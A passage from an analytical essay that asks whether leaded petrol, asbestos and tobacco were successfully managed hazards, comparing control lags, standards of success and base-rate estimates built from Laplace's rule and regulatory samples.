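Britain will be the next country to ban tobacco sales by date of birth. The Tobacco and Vapes Bill became law in April 2026, as Partridge (2026) reported in *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*. From 1 January 2027 it will be a crime throughout the United Kingdom to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, or for an adult to buy it for them, according to *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers* (2026), guidance for shops from the Department of Health and Social Care. The first people affected turn 18 that day, though smoking remains legal at any age.

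The British ban will begin 76 years after Doll and Hill's study, and in its first year it will change the law only for people who turn 18 that year. A later parliament could repeal it, as New Zealand's parliament did with its own ban. Even if the ban stays, the youngest people who can still legally buy cigarettes will not turn 65 until the end of 2073.

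## Does control after decades of harm count as success?

Leaded petrol, asbestos and tobacco all count as successes if success means only that society survived them. If it means that governments controlled them within about a generation of good evidence, only the American phase-down of leaded petrol qualifies, and even that fails if we count from the warnings of the 1920s. People who agree on all the dates and death tolls can therefore still disagree about whether society managed these hazards.

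### Four standards

Someone who calls a hazard "managed" may have any of four standards in mind:

- *Society survived* means that the hazard did not destroy the society that produced it.
- *Eventual control* means that a ban or an equally effective restriction took effect at some point, however late.
- *Timely control* means that the control lag was shorter than a limit stated in advance.
- The *share of avertable harm averted* is a percentage, with no pass mark. It is the harm that control did prevent, divided by the harm that prompt control would have prevented from the knowledge date onwards.

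Judging whether control was timely requires a time limit. Anyone setting one for these cases now already knows how they turned out, but the limit can come from a case that optimists like to cite. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the signal for action on CFCs, the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, to 1974. Rich countries stopped making them in 1996, 22 years later. A limit of 25 years would count that case as timely, with three years to spare.

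The table applies the four standards, counting from the first strong study of each hazard.

| Hazard and place | Society survived | Eventual control | Timely control (25 years) | Share of avertable harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, United States | Yes | Yes, 1986 | Yes, 21 years | About two-thirds by 2026 |
| Leaded petrol, worldwide | Yes | Yes, 2021, for cars | No, 56 years | Less than in the United States |
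| Asbestos, Britain | Yes | Yes, 1999 | No, 69 years for lung scarring, 44 for lung cancer | Small so far |
| Asbestos, worldwide | Yes | No | No | Small so far |
| Tobacco, United States | Yes | Partly | No | About a third of lung cancer deaths, 1975–2000 |
| Tobacco, worldwide | Yes | No | No | Probably less than a third |

The figures in the last column are rough. The one for American leaded petrol comes from a simple model in which a hazard does the same harm every year until control ends it completely. If control comes L years after the knowledge date, someone looking back T years after that date will find that

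share averted = (T − L) / T.

The period from 1965 to 2026 is 61 years and the lag was 21, so the share is 66 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because Americans would have burned more leaded petrol each year as they drove more, or lower, because old lead stayed in the soil. A weakness of the standard is that any hazard that ends for good will score close to 100 per cent if the count runs long enough. With a lag of 21 years, the share is 30 per cent after 30 years, 79 per cent after 100 and 96 per cent after 500. The share therefore means little without the year in which the count stops.

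According to the Dutch study, banning asbestos in 1965 would have spared 34,000 people who fell ill, or will fall ill, by 2030. For the Netherlands' actual controls to have prevented half of the preventable cases, they would have had to spare another 34,000 people by the same year. The 1993 ban can have contributed little to that, because mesothelioma takes about 40 years to appear. Earlier limits on dust must have helped, but nobody knows by how much.

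The American figure for tobacco compares the lung cancer deaths that control averted with those that would have been averted if all smoking had ended in 1964. *Temporal Trends in Lung Cancer Mortality Across 48 Countries* reports that, since lung cancer death rates peaked in each country, about 3.1 million fewer people have died of the disease than the 16.4 million expected, a reduction of 19 per cent. Men account for 95 per cent of the avoided deaths, and the count for women covers only the 37 countries where their death rate has peaked. Because the count starts at the peak, it also leaves out everyone who died while the rate was still rising, the people whom earlier control would have helped most.

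### When did people know?

The length of a control lag depends on the year chosen as its start, so the next table uses three possible dates for when each hazard became known: the first expert warning, the first strong study, and the year a government accepted the danger.

| Hazard, place and control date | First expert warning | First strong study | Official acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, United States, 1986 | 1922: 64 years | 1965: 21 years | 1973: 13 years |
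| Leaded petrol, worldwide, 2021 | 1922: 99 years | 1965: 56 years | 1973: 48 years |
| Asbestos and lung scarring, Britain, 1999 | 1898: 101 years | 1930: 69 years | 1931: 68 years |
| Asbestos and lung cancer, Britain, 1999 | 1935: 64 years | 1955: 44 years | About 1985: 14 years |
| Tobacco, United States, no control date | 1939: 87 years so far | 1950: 76 years so far | 1964: 62 years so far |

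Some of these dates are open to argument. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* traces the warning about cigarettes to a 1939 paper by two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* says that scientists did not consider the link proven until 1954. Tobacco misses a 25-year limit whichever starting date is used. For American leaded petrol, the choice of date decides the result, because it meets the limit if the count starts in 1965 but misses it by a wide margin if the count starts in 1922.

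Official acceptance is the worst of the three dates to use, because a government can shorten its measured lag by delaying acceptance. Within a year of Merewether and Price's study, Britain accepted that asbestos scarred the lungs, and its lag for that disease is 68 years. It took about thirty years after Doll's study to compensate anyone for lung cancer from asbestos, and its lag for lung cancer is 14 years. It is absurd that Britain's slower acceptance of the cancer counts as much better handling by this measure.

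Counting from the first expert warning has the opposite fault. Somebody has worried about almost every new product, so this date makes every hazard look neglected. One doctor may also know of a danger that the government does not yet recognise. Tweedale and Hansen (1998), in *Protecting the workers*, trace medical knowledge of asbestos back to Murray's patient in 1899, but they add that the case aroused little interest when a government inquiry heard of it.

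The first strong study is the fairest of the three starting points, but it can still mislead. Its date depends on whether anyone looks for the harm and is free to publish, so a company that suppresses research makes the eventual response look faster. In 1943, according to Times Higher Education's *Hazards of unsettling the dust*, the American pathologist Leroy Gardner told his sponsors that mice exposed to asbestos had developed too many lung tumours. Publication was forbidden, and industry experts condemned the science. If a paper published in 1943 had set the date of knowledge, the British lag for lung cancer would be 56 years instead of 44.

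### The hindsight objection

Early evidence looks clearer today than it did at the time, because we now know which warnings came true. Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late?*, makes this argument about the British asbestos rules of 1931. The women inspectors' remarks on asbestos in 1899 filled less than six lines of a 536-page report, and the industry employed only 3,762 people in 1921. Doctors easily mistook asbestosis for tuberculosis, sick workers left the factories before inspectors could see them, and dust researchers were concentrating on silica.

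Bartrip also says that nobody involved in making the rules complained of delay. Thomas Legge, formerly the government's senior medical inspector of factories and by 1931 the trade unions' medical adviser, praised the speed of the response. Legge opposed lax regulation and had resigned from the inspectorate because the government would not ban lead paint.

Morris Greenberg, who wrote the European Environment Agency's history of asbestos with David Gee, takes the other side. In *Selikoff, asbestos and “la trahison des clercs”* (2008), he argues that reports from England, France and Italy had left no doubt about the danger by 1912. One of these reports came in 1910, when the inspectorate learned that five people had died of phthisis, a wasting lung disease, within five years at an asbestos factory with fewer than 40 workers. That is a death rate of at least 25 per 1,000 a year. Edgar Collis,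 a medical inspector, visited the factory and recommended yearly medical checks, but left asbestos out of his 1915 lectures on dust diseases.

"No doubt" is still too strong, because phthisis usually meant tuberculosis and five deaths are few. When the British asked about Canada's asbestos miners in 1912, Canadian officials replied that the women at a large mine and mill looked strong and healthy and that deaths from lung disease were no higher than elsewhere. Greenberg acknowledges that Legge was the only medical inspector for the whole United Kingdom until 1908, and that lead, anthrax and silica dust were doing far more damage than the young asbestos industry.

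Bartrip is right that nobody in 1910 had the evidence for a ban, but that is a much weaker excuse for failing to investigate. Merewether and Price needed only about two years and 363 workers to establish that asbestos dust caused lung disease. Turner Brothers had been operating in Rochdale since 1880, so a similar survey could have found long-serving workers well before the First World War. Legge came to much the same view in a 1934 book, where he wrote that he and his colleagues had badly missed their chances to discover and prevent the disease.

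The claim that critics are relying on hindsight is even weaker for the years after 1931. Bartrip defends the rules by pointing out that recorded asbestos deaths only doubled between 1931 and 1957, while imports grew by more than 600 per cent. But asbestosis develops slowly, so the deaths in 1957 came from exposure in earlier decades, when imports were smaller. Greenberg adds that American courts later forced companies to open their archives, and that the contents refuted the hindsight claim.

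The hindsight objection is even weaker for leaded petrol and tobacco. The committee that cleared leaded petrol in 1926 asked for research into slow poisoning, so its members knew at the time that this evidence was missing. By 1964 the American government had accepted that smoking caused lung cancer.

Hindsight can also mislead because people remember Deane and Henderson, who were right, and forget the experts whose fears came to nothing. If most early warnings are false, a government that acted on all of them would do a lot of damage. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases in which governments had acted on false warnings. They checked 88 alarms that critics of regulation had called needless against the current science. About a third were real risks, and the evidence on another third was unsettled. Only four were false alarms: the American swine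 flu campaign of 1976, which itself caused some deaths, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize.

Those results undermine a common complaint about overregulation, but they don't show how often early warnings are wrong. Hansen and Tickner counted a false alarm only if a government had acted on it, which excluded the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. A 1998 paper on 12 children started that scare, and withdrawing the vaccine would have exposed many more children to measles. Murray's single case of asbestos disease was no better evidence in 1906. The sensible response to both was a proper study. Researchers did this for the vaccine, but nobody did it for asbestos until 1928.

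### The case for calling them successes

Admirers of tobacco control regard it as an outright success. David Levy, the senior author of the study that credited it with preventing eight million early deaths in the United States, calls it "the most dramatic and successful public health campaign in modern history" in Medical Xpress' *50 years of tobacco control significantly extended lives of 8 million Americans* (2014). The University of Michigan puts the gain at 157 million years of life, or nearly 20 years for each person who benefited.

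Companies in all three industries were also formidable opponents, with money, lawyers, friendly scientists and products that were part of daily life. Gee and Greenberg report that Turner Brothers' profits peaked at almost £9 million a year in 1965. By 1994 the company had arranged to pay up to £1 billion in asbestos claims. Ethyl lost in court over leaded petrol, and Canada lost at the World Trade Organization over asbestos. An optimist can reasonably argue that governments and courts able to beat industries like these can also beat weaker ones.

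Exposure also fell more than most people would have predicted in 1960. Lead in Utah residents' hair dropped about a hundredfold, American industry almost stopped using raw asbestos, and the share of American adults who smoke fell by nearly three-quarters.

These are real achievements, and leaving them out of the record would be as misleading as leaving out the deaths. They show that people could force a change, but not that they did so promptly. The victories over industry were also uneven. General Motors wanted unleaded petrol for its own reasons by 1970, and the cigarette companies are still profitable.

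### Did the benefits outweigh the harm?

The products were useful, so an optimist might add that decades of use were worth the harm. For that to be true, the product must have been better than the best available substitute, because people would have used the substitute under a ban. The people it hurt must also have been more or less the people who gained, or have received fair compensation, because a benefit to one person does not cancel an injury to another.

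Leaded petrol fails on both counts. Other remedies for engine knock existed in the 1920s, so lead's advantage was its lower price. This benefited drivers at first, but the advantage had gone by 1986, since EPA's economists expected the final cut in lead to save motorists more than it cost refiners. Fuel companies and drivers had shared the gains, while the lead had entered the blood of children whose families might not own a car.

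The case for asbestos is better, at least for the early years. Legge believed in 1931 that it had no suitable alternative, and partly for that reason he supported rules on asbestos dust but wanted lead paint banned. Asbestos probably saved fewer lives than enthusiasts thought, however. Even the 1919 claim about theatre fires comes to only about 2,100 people worldwide over two decades, and nearly as many died of mesothelioma in Great Britain in 2024 alone. That claim covers only theatres, though, and no one has added up the lives that asbestos saved in ships, factories and homes.

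The later decades are harder to defend, because substitutes were already available for most uses. Gee and Greenberg blame the slow spread of substitutes partly on cartels of asbestos companies and partly on the low price of asbestos, which did not include the cost of treating the sick or cleaning up buildings. An early switch would have needed care, because other long, thin and durable fibres can probably cause cancer too, although mineral wool and glass fibre seem to be much safer.

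Some of the people harmed by asbestos also gained from it, because workers earned wages, but the exchange was hardly fair. Turner Brothers paid widows of men with asbestosis sums such as £1 a week, which had barely changed since the 1930s when campaigners exposed them decades later. Workers' wives and children, and people who lived near a factory, were also exposed to the dust but earned no wages for it.

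With tobacco, the person who enjoys the product is usually the person who falls ill. For most of the twentieth century, smokers also had no close substitute for cigarettes. Tobacco is therefore the best of the three cases for the net-benefit argument, provided that smokers knew the risk and could act on that knowledge. South Korea's supreme court concluded that they did know, because newspapers had reported the danger since the 1960s. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on that judgment, objects that many long-term smokers may have started too young to understand the danger fully. Most adult smokers also want to stop, so the argument covers only a minority of smokers and does not cover the people who breathe their smoke.

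### A standard that nobody can fail

The main problem with counting eventual control as success is that it sets no deadline. Asbestos mines still operate in four large countries, 71 years after Doll's study. A critic might call that a failure, but a defender can always reply that the problem has not been solved yet. This means only a catastrophe that left nobody to control the hazard could count against the claim that hazards are eventually controlled.

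Many cases will also come to count as successes simply because time passes. Most products eventually go out of use because something better or cheaper replaces them. American companies had given up nearly all uses of asbestos by the time the government banned it, partly because they feared lawsuits and partly because newer materials had become available. If every dangerous product eventually disappears, a list of those that have disappeared is weak evidence of how well people manage danger.

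A defender could rightly object that eventual control is better than none, and that it was not inevitable that Algeria would stop selling leaded petrol. But counting any eventual control as success does not distinguish good responses from bad ones. The Dutch ban on asbestos in 1993 counts as "managed", and so would a ban in 1965, although 34,000 people's health depended on the difference.

If success only requires that a hazard ends at some point, a government that acts early gains nothing by this standard and still has to pay for acting. The European Environment Agency points out that the costs of prevention are usually visible, immediate and easy to assign, whereas the costs of doing nothing are spread out and arrive later. Officials therefore already have reasons to wait, and this standard gives them another. The agency's *More or less precaution?* also criticises scientists who demand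 very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm, a demand that appears harmless when there is no deadline for ending the hazard.

Setting a time limit settles whether late control counts as success, though any particular limit is open to dispute. Under a 25-year limit, worldwide control of asbestos and tobacco has failed, and anyone who calls it a success has to defend a longer limit in public.

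### What if optimists claim only survival?

An optimist can avoid this problem by claiming only that history shows humanity survives its hazards, though not necessarily quickly or without loss. Leaded petrol, asbestos and tobacco are not counterexamples to this claim, because none of them came close to destroying a society.

We can only look back on hazards that humanity survived. Historians can study societies that collapsed, but nobody would be left to study the end of humanity. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) describes this problem for natural disasters. Even if cosmic accidents sterilised a typical planet every 10,000 years, any observers would be on a planet that had been lucky so far. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concludes that people who rely on the historical record will systematically underestimate how often such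 disasters happen.

Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Suppose humanity has developed 20 technologies that could have wiped it out. If each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of surviving all 20 was 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, it was 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. Survival is nearly seven times as likely under the lower risk, so having survived seems to be good evidence that the risk is low. Tegmark and Bostrom would answer that anyone who asks about the risk is certain to find that humanity has survived, whichever figure is correct, and so learns nothing from it.

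Thomas compares this with a man who wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet protects the heart. If he seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat that way, he learns nothing from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. If he picks ten people at random when they are young and all of them reach 100, he learns a great deal. Thomas argues that humanity's long survival can be evidence of the second sort, because humanity is more likely to have survived this long if the risk is low. That seems right, since people should judge by the evidence they have, even if they could not have observed the alternative.

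Even so, Thomas's argument does not help an optimist who wants to count these three hazards. Leaded petrol could not have ended humanity, so humanity would have survived it whether people were good or hopeless at managing deadly technologies. In the example, adding leaded petrol, asbestos and tobacco leaves both the 82 per cent and the 12 per cent unchanged. The evidence has to come from technologies that could have killed everyone, and there have been few of those. Thomas says that there is little evidence to use when a catastrophe would be of a new kind, and Tegmark and Bostrom's estimate of the risk excludes disasters that only new technology makes possible.

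An optimist who claims only that humanity survives new technologies can therefore stop the three cases from counting against the argument, but cannot also cite them as evidence for it. This claim is also much weaker than the word "managed" suggests, because it would still be true if every new technology killed as many people as tobacco has.

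## How does the record of past risk management change when these cases are counted?

Adding leaded petrol, asbestos and tobacco to a list of well-managed hazards can make the record look better or worse, depending on what counts as success. From five good examples, an optimist could estimate an 86 per cent chance that people will manage the next hazard. With the three slow cases included, the estimate rises to 90 per cent if control in some countries is enough, and falls to 60 per cent if control must be worldwide and timely. Counting years or deaths instead of cases gives different answers. None of these figures is a reliable base rate, because anyone choosing the eight cases already knows how they turned out. Collections of cases that researchers chose in other ways suggest that governments usually act faster than they did on these three, but nobody designed them to measure the delay before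 a hazard is controlled.

### Counting cases

Suppose an optimist's list consists of cars, aircraft, mains electricity, nuclear weapons and the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, and that people controlled all five worldwide and in good time. The second assumption is generous, since more than a million people still die on the roads every year, but it means that any change in the result comes from adding the three slow cases.

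Five successes in five cases is a rate of 100 per cent, which is far too confident a forecast after so few trials. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a more cautious rule:

estimated chance of success = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains the reasoning with billiard balls. A ball rolls onto a table, and the place where it stops represents the unknown chance of success. Five more balls follow, and each one that stops to the left of the first counts as a success. If all five do, the first ball is the rightmost of the six. A seventh ball is equally likely to stop in any of the five gaps between them or at either end. Six of these seven positions are to the left of the first ball, so the chance of another success is 6/7, or 86 per cent.

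| Cases and standard | Successes | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Five celebrated cases | 5 of 5 | 86 per cent |
| All eight, control in some countries | 8 of 8 | 90 per cent |
| All eight, control worldwide | 6 of 8 | 70 per cent |
| All eight, worldwide and within 25 years | 5 of 8 | 60 per cent |

The last two rows differ only on leaded petrol, which ended worldwide but too late to count as timely. The 90 per cent figure also depends on counting the steep fall in American and British smoking as control. Requiring a ban would make tobacco a failure and lower the estimate to 80 per cent. If timely control in one country is enough, the American phase-down of leaded petrol counts as a success when the count starts in 1965, which raises the bottom figure to 70 per cent.

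The fall from 86 per cent to 60 also depends on what people assumed before they looked at any cases. Laplace's rule treats every possible success rate as equally likely at the start, which gives practically no weight to the possibility that people manage every hazard. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, discuss an alternative from Haldane, a British biologist, that gives that possibility weight of its own. If it gets half of the initial weight, five successes in five cases give an estimate of 48/49, or 98 per cent. But a single failure rules it out, and five successes in eight cases then give 60 per cent, as under Laplace's rule. The three added cases therefore lower the estimate more for an optimist who initially gave weight to that possibility than for one who did not.

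### Counting years

Laplace's rule treats each hazard as a pass or a fail, so British asbestos would get the same score if control had taken 26 years instead of 69. Another method uses the dates to estimate how likely control is in any one year. It adds up the years in which people knew about each hazard but had not yet controlled it, then divides the number of hazards controlled by that total.

In the United States, 71 years passed between the 1925 conference on leaded petrol and the 1996 ban. In Britain, 69 years passed between Merewether and Price's study of asbestos in 1930 and the ban in 1999. American tobacco has gone 76 years since the hospital studies of 1950 without a control date. That makes two controls in 216 years, or about 0.9 per cent a year. The chance of control within ten years is then

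1 − (1 − 0.0093)¹⁰ = 9 per cent.

Tobacco has to be counted differently because its lag has not ended. Suppose someone tests three light bulbs. One fails after 69 hours and another after 71, while the third is still lit when the test stops at 76 hours. Averaging only the failed bulbs gives a lifetime of 70 hours, which is too short because it ignores the bulb that lasted longest. Treating the third bulb as having failed at 76 hours also understates its life. The fair method is to count its 76 hours of use but no failure. With hazards, either mistake makes people look quicker to control them than they are, raising the estimated chance of control within ten years from 9 per cent to 13.

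The answer also depends on which cases and dates go in:

| Cases | Controls | Years | Chance per year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three slow cases | 2 | 216 | 0.9 per cent | 9 per cent |
| The same, plus ozone (1974–1987) | 3 | 229 | 1.3 per cent | 12 per cent |
| The same four, with leaded petrol as 1965–1986 and ozone as 1974–1996 | 3 | 188 | 1.6 per cent | 15 per cent |
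| All eight, allowing each celebrated case 25 years | 7 | 341 | 2.1 per cent | 19 per cent |

In the second row, the ozone problem counts as controlled in 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The date in the third row is 1996, when CFC production ended in rich countries.

It might seem natural to apply Laplace's rule to years as well as to cases. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, show why this fails. They imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. If the decade counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 67 per cent chance that the next decade will be quiet too. If it counts as ten yearly trials, the chance is 52 per cent. The answer should not depend on how finely someone divides up the calendar. They recommend this formula instead:

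chance of no event in the next t years = (1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

Here S is the number of events seen in T years. With two controls in 216 years, the formula gives an 87 per cent chance of going another ten years without control, and so a 13 per cent chance of control. This is higher than 9 per cent because the formula in effect adds one imaginary event to the record. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the added event makes the estimate too hopeful when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

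Both methods assume that the yearly chance of control never changes, which is unrealistic. When the evidence is new, scientists still dispute it and the industry is usually at its strongest. Decades later there are more studies, substitutes and victims. The three slow cases follow this pattern. None was controlled in its first 50 years, a combined total of 150 years. Two were controlled in the combined 66 years after that, a rate of 3 per cent a year, or 26 per cent within ten years. The overall figure of 9 per cent within ten years is therefore probably too high for a newly recognised hazard of this kind, and too low for one known about for half a century.

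When the celebrated cases are included, the assumption of a single yearly rate fails in a different way. A 2.1 per cent chance of control each year implies that people would control about 40 per cent of hazards within 25 years, but in the invented record they controlled five of the eight, or 62 per cent. A single rate fits badly because the list mixes hazards that people control quickly with hazards they control slowly. The longer a hazard in such a list has gone uncontrolled, the more likely it is to be one that people control slowly.

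### Weighting by harm

Both methods give aircraft as much weight as tobacco, though tobacco has killed vastly more people. The obvious correction is to weight each hazard by its harm:

weighted score = Σ(w × s) / Σw

Here w is the weight of a hazard, s is the share of its harm that control averted, and Σ is the sum over all eight hazards. For American tobacco, s is 31 per cent, because control averted 8.0 million of the 25.7 million deaths that would otherwise have occurred. 2 Minute Medicine's *Number of lives saved due to tobacco control continues to rise* gives a range of 7.4 to 8.3 million deaths averted, which puts s between 29 and 32 per cent. That narrow range does not show how many smokers would have quit without government action.

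Each hazard could be weighted by the harm that people actually suffered. Smoking killed about 17.7 million Americans between 1964 and 2012. Suppose the other seven hazards killed another 4 million between them in the same years, about half of them on the roads. The weighted score would then be 25 per cent if control of those seven had failed completely and 44 per cent if it had worked perfectly. Tobacco largely determines the score, and the optimist's five examples have little effect on it.

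This weighting is unfair to the optimist, because the better people manage a hazard, the less harm it does and the less it counts. A hazard that people controlled before anyone died would have a weight of zero, so the most complete successes would disappear from the record.

Weighting by the harm that was possible avoids this but makes the score depend mostly on nuclear weapons. Suppose a nuclear war would have killed a billion people, and the other seven hazards would have killed 300 million worldwide if nobody had controlled them. Nuclear weapons score 100 per cent because there has been no nuclear war, so the weighted score is at least 77 per cent, even if every effort to control tobacco, asbestos and the rest had failed completely. A nuclear war would have limited the score to 23 per cent at most, however well people had managed everything else.

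The perfect score for nuclear weapons is also doubtful, because luck may have prevented some of the deaths that the score attributes to treaties and caution. Nobody knows how likely war was with or without controls, but if the chance of war by now would have been 60 per cent without them and was 30 per cent with them, the controls averted only half of the expected deaths. The lowest possible score would then drop from 77 per cent to 38 per cent. The nuclear case is also as unfinished as the tobacco case, because the weapons still exist.

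Specialists in regulation have argued about the same problem. The political scientist David Vogel claimed that Europe had become more cautious than the United States about health and environmental risks since 1990. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, replied that a random sample of 100 risks showed no such general shift. Vogel suggested that weighting the risks by importance would support his claim. Wiener and colleagues answered by pointing to two very large hazards, tobacco and fine-particle air pollution, which they said arguably do the most damage to health. The United States, they argued, had been more cautious than Europe about both since 1990.

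An estimate of the chance that people will control the next hazard should count each past hazard once. Weights are useful for estimating how much harm to expect, but reporting tobacco and nuclear weapons separately is more informative than averaging them with aircraft.

### Too few cases, too closely related

Eight cases are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With five successes in five cases, Laplace's method gives a 90 per cent chance that the true rate is between 61 and 99 per cent. With five in eight, the range is 35 to 83 per cent. These ranges overlap a good deal, so the fall in the estimate from 86 to 60 per cent is much less informative than it looks.

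The ranges should be wider still, because the calculation treats the cases as independent and they are not. Thomas Midgley, who discovered that lead stopped engine knock, later led the work at General Motors that produced the first CFCs, the main chemicals that thinned the ozone layer. Richard Doll established the link to lung cancer for both asbestos workers and smokers in Britain. Many health agencies, courts and legislatures dealt with more than one of these hazards, often in the same decades. Whatever delayed a government's response to one hazard probably also delayed its response to the others.

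A crude way to allow for this is to count closely related cases as one. If leaded petrol, asbestos and tobacco count as a single failure, the record is five successes in six cases, and the estimate rises from 60 to 75 per cent. But an optimist who does this should treat the successes the same way. Engineers made cars, aircraft and electricity safer by similar means, investigating accidents and setting standards. If those three also count as one success, the record is three successes in four cases, and the estimate falls to 67 per cent.

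An optimist could more strongly object that the three added cases are as hand-picked as the original five, and this is correct. Adding cases chosen to support one side to cases chosen to support the other does not produce a fair sample, so neither 86 per cent nor 60 per cent is a true base rate.

Hand-picked cases can still disprove the claim that people always control hazards in time, since one failure is enough, however unusual the hazard. They can also show how fragile an estimate is. If three well-known cases can move it by 26 points, the original list was too short to support a forecast. But they cannot show what usually happens, which requires a sample chosen without looking at the outcomes.

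### Collections of failures and of false alarms

The best-known collection of hazards that were managed slowly is *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013. The first has 14 case studies, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, and the second added 20 more, according to UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning*. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely*, a report on a 2021 workshop of scientists and policy experts, describes the collection as documenting dozens of hazardous agents that governments failed to restrict for decades after the first warnings.

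The agency selected hazards with a history of harm, rather than drawing a sample, and asked whether people could have acted sooner. Hansen and Tickner say that all the cases in the 2001 volume were *false negatives*, meaning that there were early warnings but nobody took preventive action. Scoring all 14 as failures would give a Laplace estimate of 1/16, or 6 per cent, for the chance of timely control. That figure is as meaningless as the optimist's 86 per cent, because neither comes from a representative sample.

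The 2001 volume includes the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which optimists count among their best examples. The agency focused on the warnings that were ignored, while optimists point to the treaty that followed. Both accounts are accurate, so the same case could count as either a failure or a success.

While preparing the first volume, the agency's editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received none that were suitable. To fill that gap, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms in the second volume.

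The 88 cases were also chosen by outcome. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts and took most of their cases from a handful of books and reports. Some of these sources had titles that stated their conclusion, such as the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. Even so, only four of the alarms proved clearly false. Acid rain was one of the supposed scares that turned out to be a real danger. A government research programme found that it had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States.

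Four out of 88 is less than 5 per cent, but the figure is low partly because of how a false alarm was defined. A case counted only if officials had acted and strong later evidence showed that the suspected danger did not exist. Such evidence is hard to get. At the time of the review, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as "probably not carcinogenic". Many harmless products could therefore remain undecided indefinitely. If every case in the undecided third proved harmless, and governments had acted on all of them, false alarms would make up about 38 per cent of the list.

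The known false alarms did far less harm than the three slow hazards. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture mistakenly expected a maize disease to return and had more maize planted in response. In 1976 President Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole American population against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and about 40 million people were vaccinated. The campaign caused some deaths, but nowhere near as many as tobacco or asbestos.

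### Samples chosen without regard to outcome

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a better sample of warnings, drawn from 31 public controversies over technology between 1948 and 1971 that Edward Lawless had listed in 1977. Lawless chose the cases because people argued about them, and the outcomes of many were still unknown at the time. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, Mazur judged with hindsight that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

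By this count, 58 per cent of prominent warnings were right. That is a much higher rate of false alarms than Hansen and Tickner found, although Mazur's book was one of their main sources. The difference probably comes from their stricter definition, since many mistaken warnings never led to any official action. Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were more often right than those from officials or campaigners, while the amount of publicity made no difference. But the sample is small and leaves out dangers that never reached the newspapers, and a valid warning is not the same as a controlled hazard. Asbestos was one of the cases, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*

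The random sample that Wiener and colleagues used against Vogel is better suited to estimating a base rate. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) gathered every list of risks they could find in studies published since 1970, which gave them nearly 12,000 entries from 252 sources. They removed risks from other regions and risks that no government could regulate, then merged the duplicates. That left 2,878 distinct risks, from which they drew 100 at random.

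Researchers found no regulation in either Europe or the United States for 12 of the 100 risks. If the other 88 count as successes, Laplace's rule gives 89/102, or 87 per cent, almost the same as the figure from the optimist's five examples. This supports the optimist's case, because nobody chose the 100 risks for having turned out well.

Hammitt and colleagues recorded only whether rules existed and whether Europe or the United States had the stricter ones, not whether anyone obeyed them or whether they worked. By that standard, Britain's 1931 asbestos rules would count as dealing with the hazard even if they had failed. The researchers also did not try to establish when people first learned of each risk, so their data cannot show how long governments took to respond. Their list of risks came mainly from academic studies of what people worry about, which leaves out any danger that nobody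 had yet noticed.

Adding a knowledge date and a control date to each of those 100 risks would test the argument from past management much better than any list of famous cases. It would also take a lot of work, since building the list took a full-time researcher and six part-time assistants about a year, and sorting and scoring the risks took two more researchers another year. Wiener and colleagues later described plans to study a representative sample of 30 risks in more depth.

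Some studies of chemicals do measure time:

- The European Environmental Bureau, a coalition of campaign groups, looked at 1,109 chemicals that the European Union had regulated or was still assessing. It concluded that regulating one takes about 20 years, the Food Packaging Forum reported in 2022.
- Rolf Halden of Arizona State University found that about 14 years typically pass between the first safety concern about a chemical and appropriate action, according to a 2014 report by the Food Packaging Forum.
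- *Rationale for Environmental Hygiene towards global protection of fetuses and young children* puts the average time from the European Union's official identification of a highly dangerous substance to its phase-out at seven years. The average rose from 6.5 years for substances identified in 2008–2010 to 7.7 for those identified in 2011–2013.

All of these lags are well under 25 years, compared with 69 to 76 years for the slow cases in the first calculation. Leaded petrol, asbestos and tobacco were therefore probably controlled much more slowly than the typical chemical hazard, and a pessimist who treats them as normal makes the opposite mistake to an optimist who leaves them out.

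However, the comparison makes regulators look faster than they are. The seven-year figure starts when officials formally identify a substance, which may be long after the first good study. It also covers only substances that have a phase-out date, and leaving out those still waiting for one makes the typical delay look shorter. The 20-year figure is the sum of the median times for each step, which need not equal the median time for the whole process. Halden's figure starts earliest, but "appropriate action" may fall well short of a ban.

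Reviews of the research on delay cannot fill the gap either. In *Time lags in environmental governance*, Hocherman, Trop and Ghermandi (2025) reviewed 101 publications, more than 40 per cent of them on climate change. They selected publications that discussed delay, so problems that governments solved quickly were less likely to appear.

### Splitting the record

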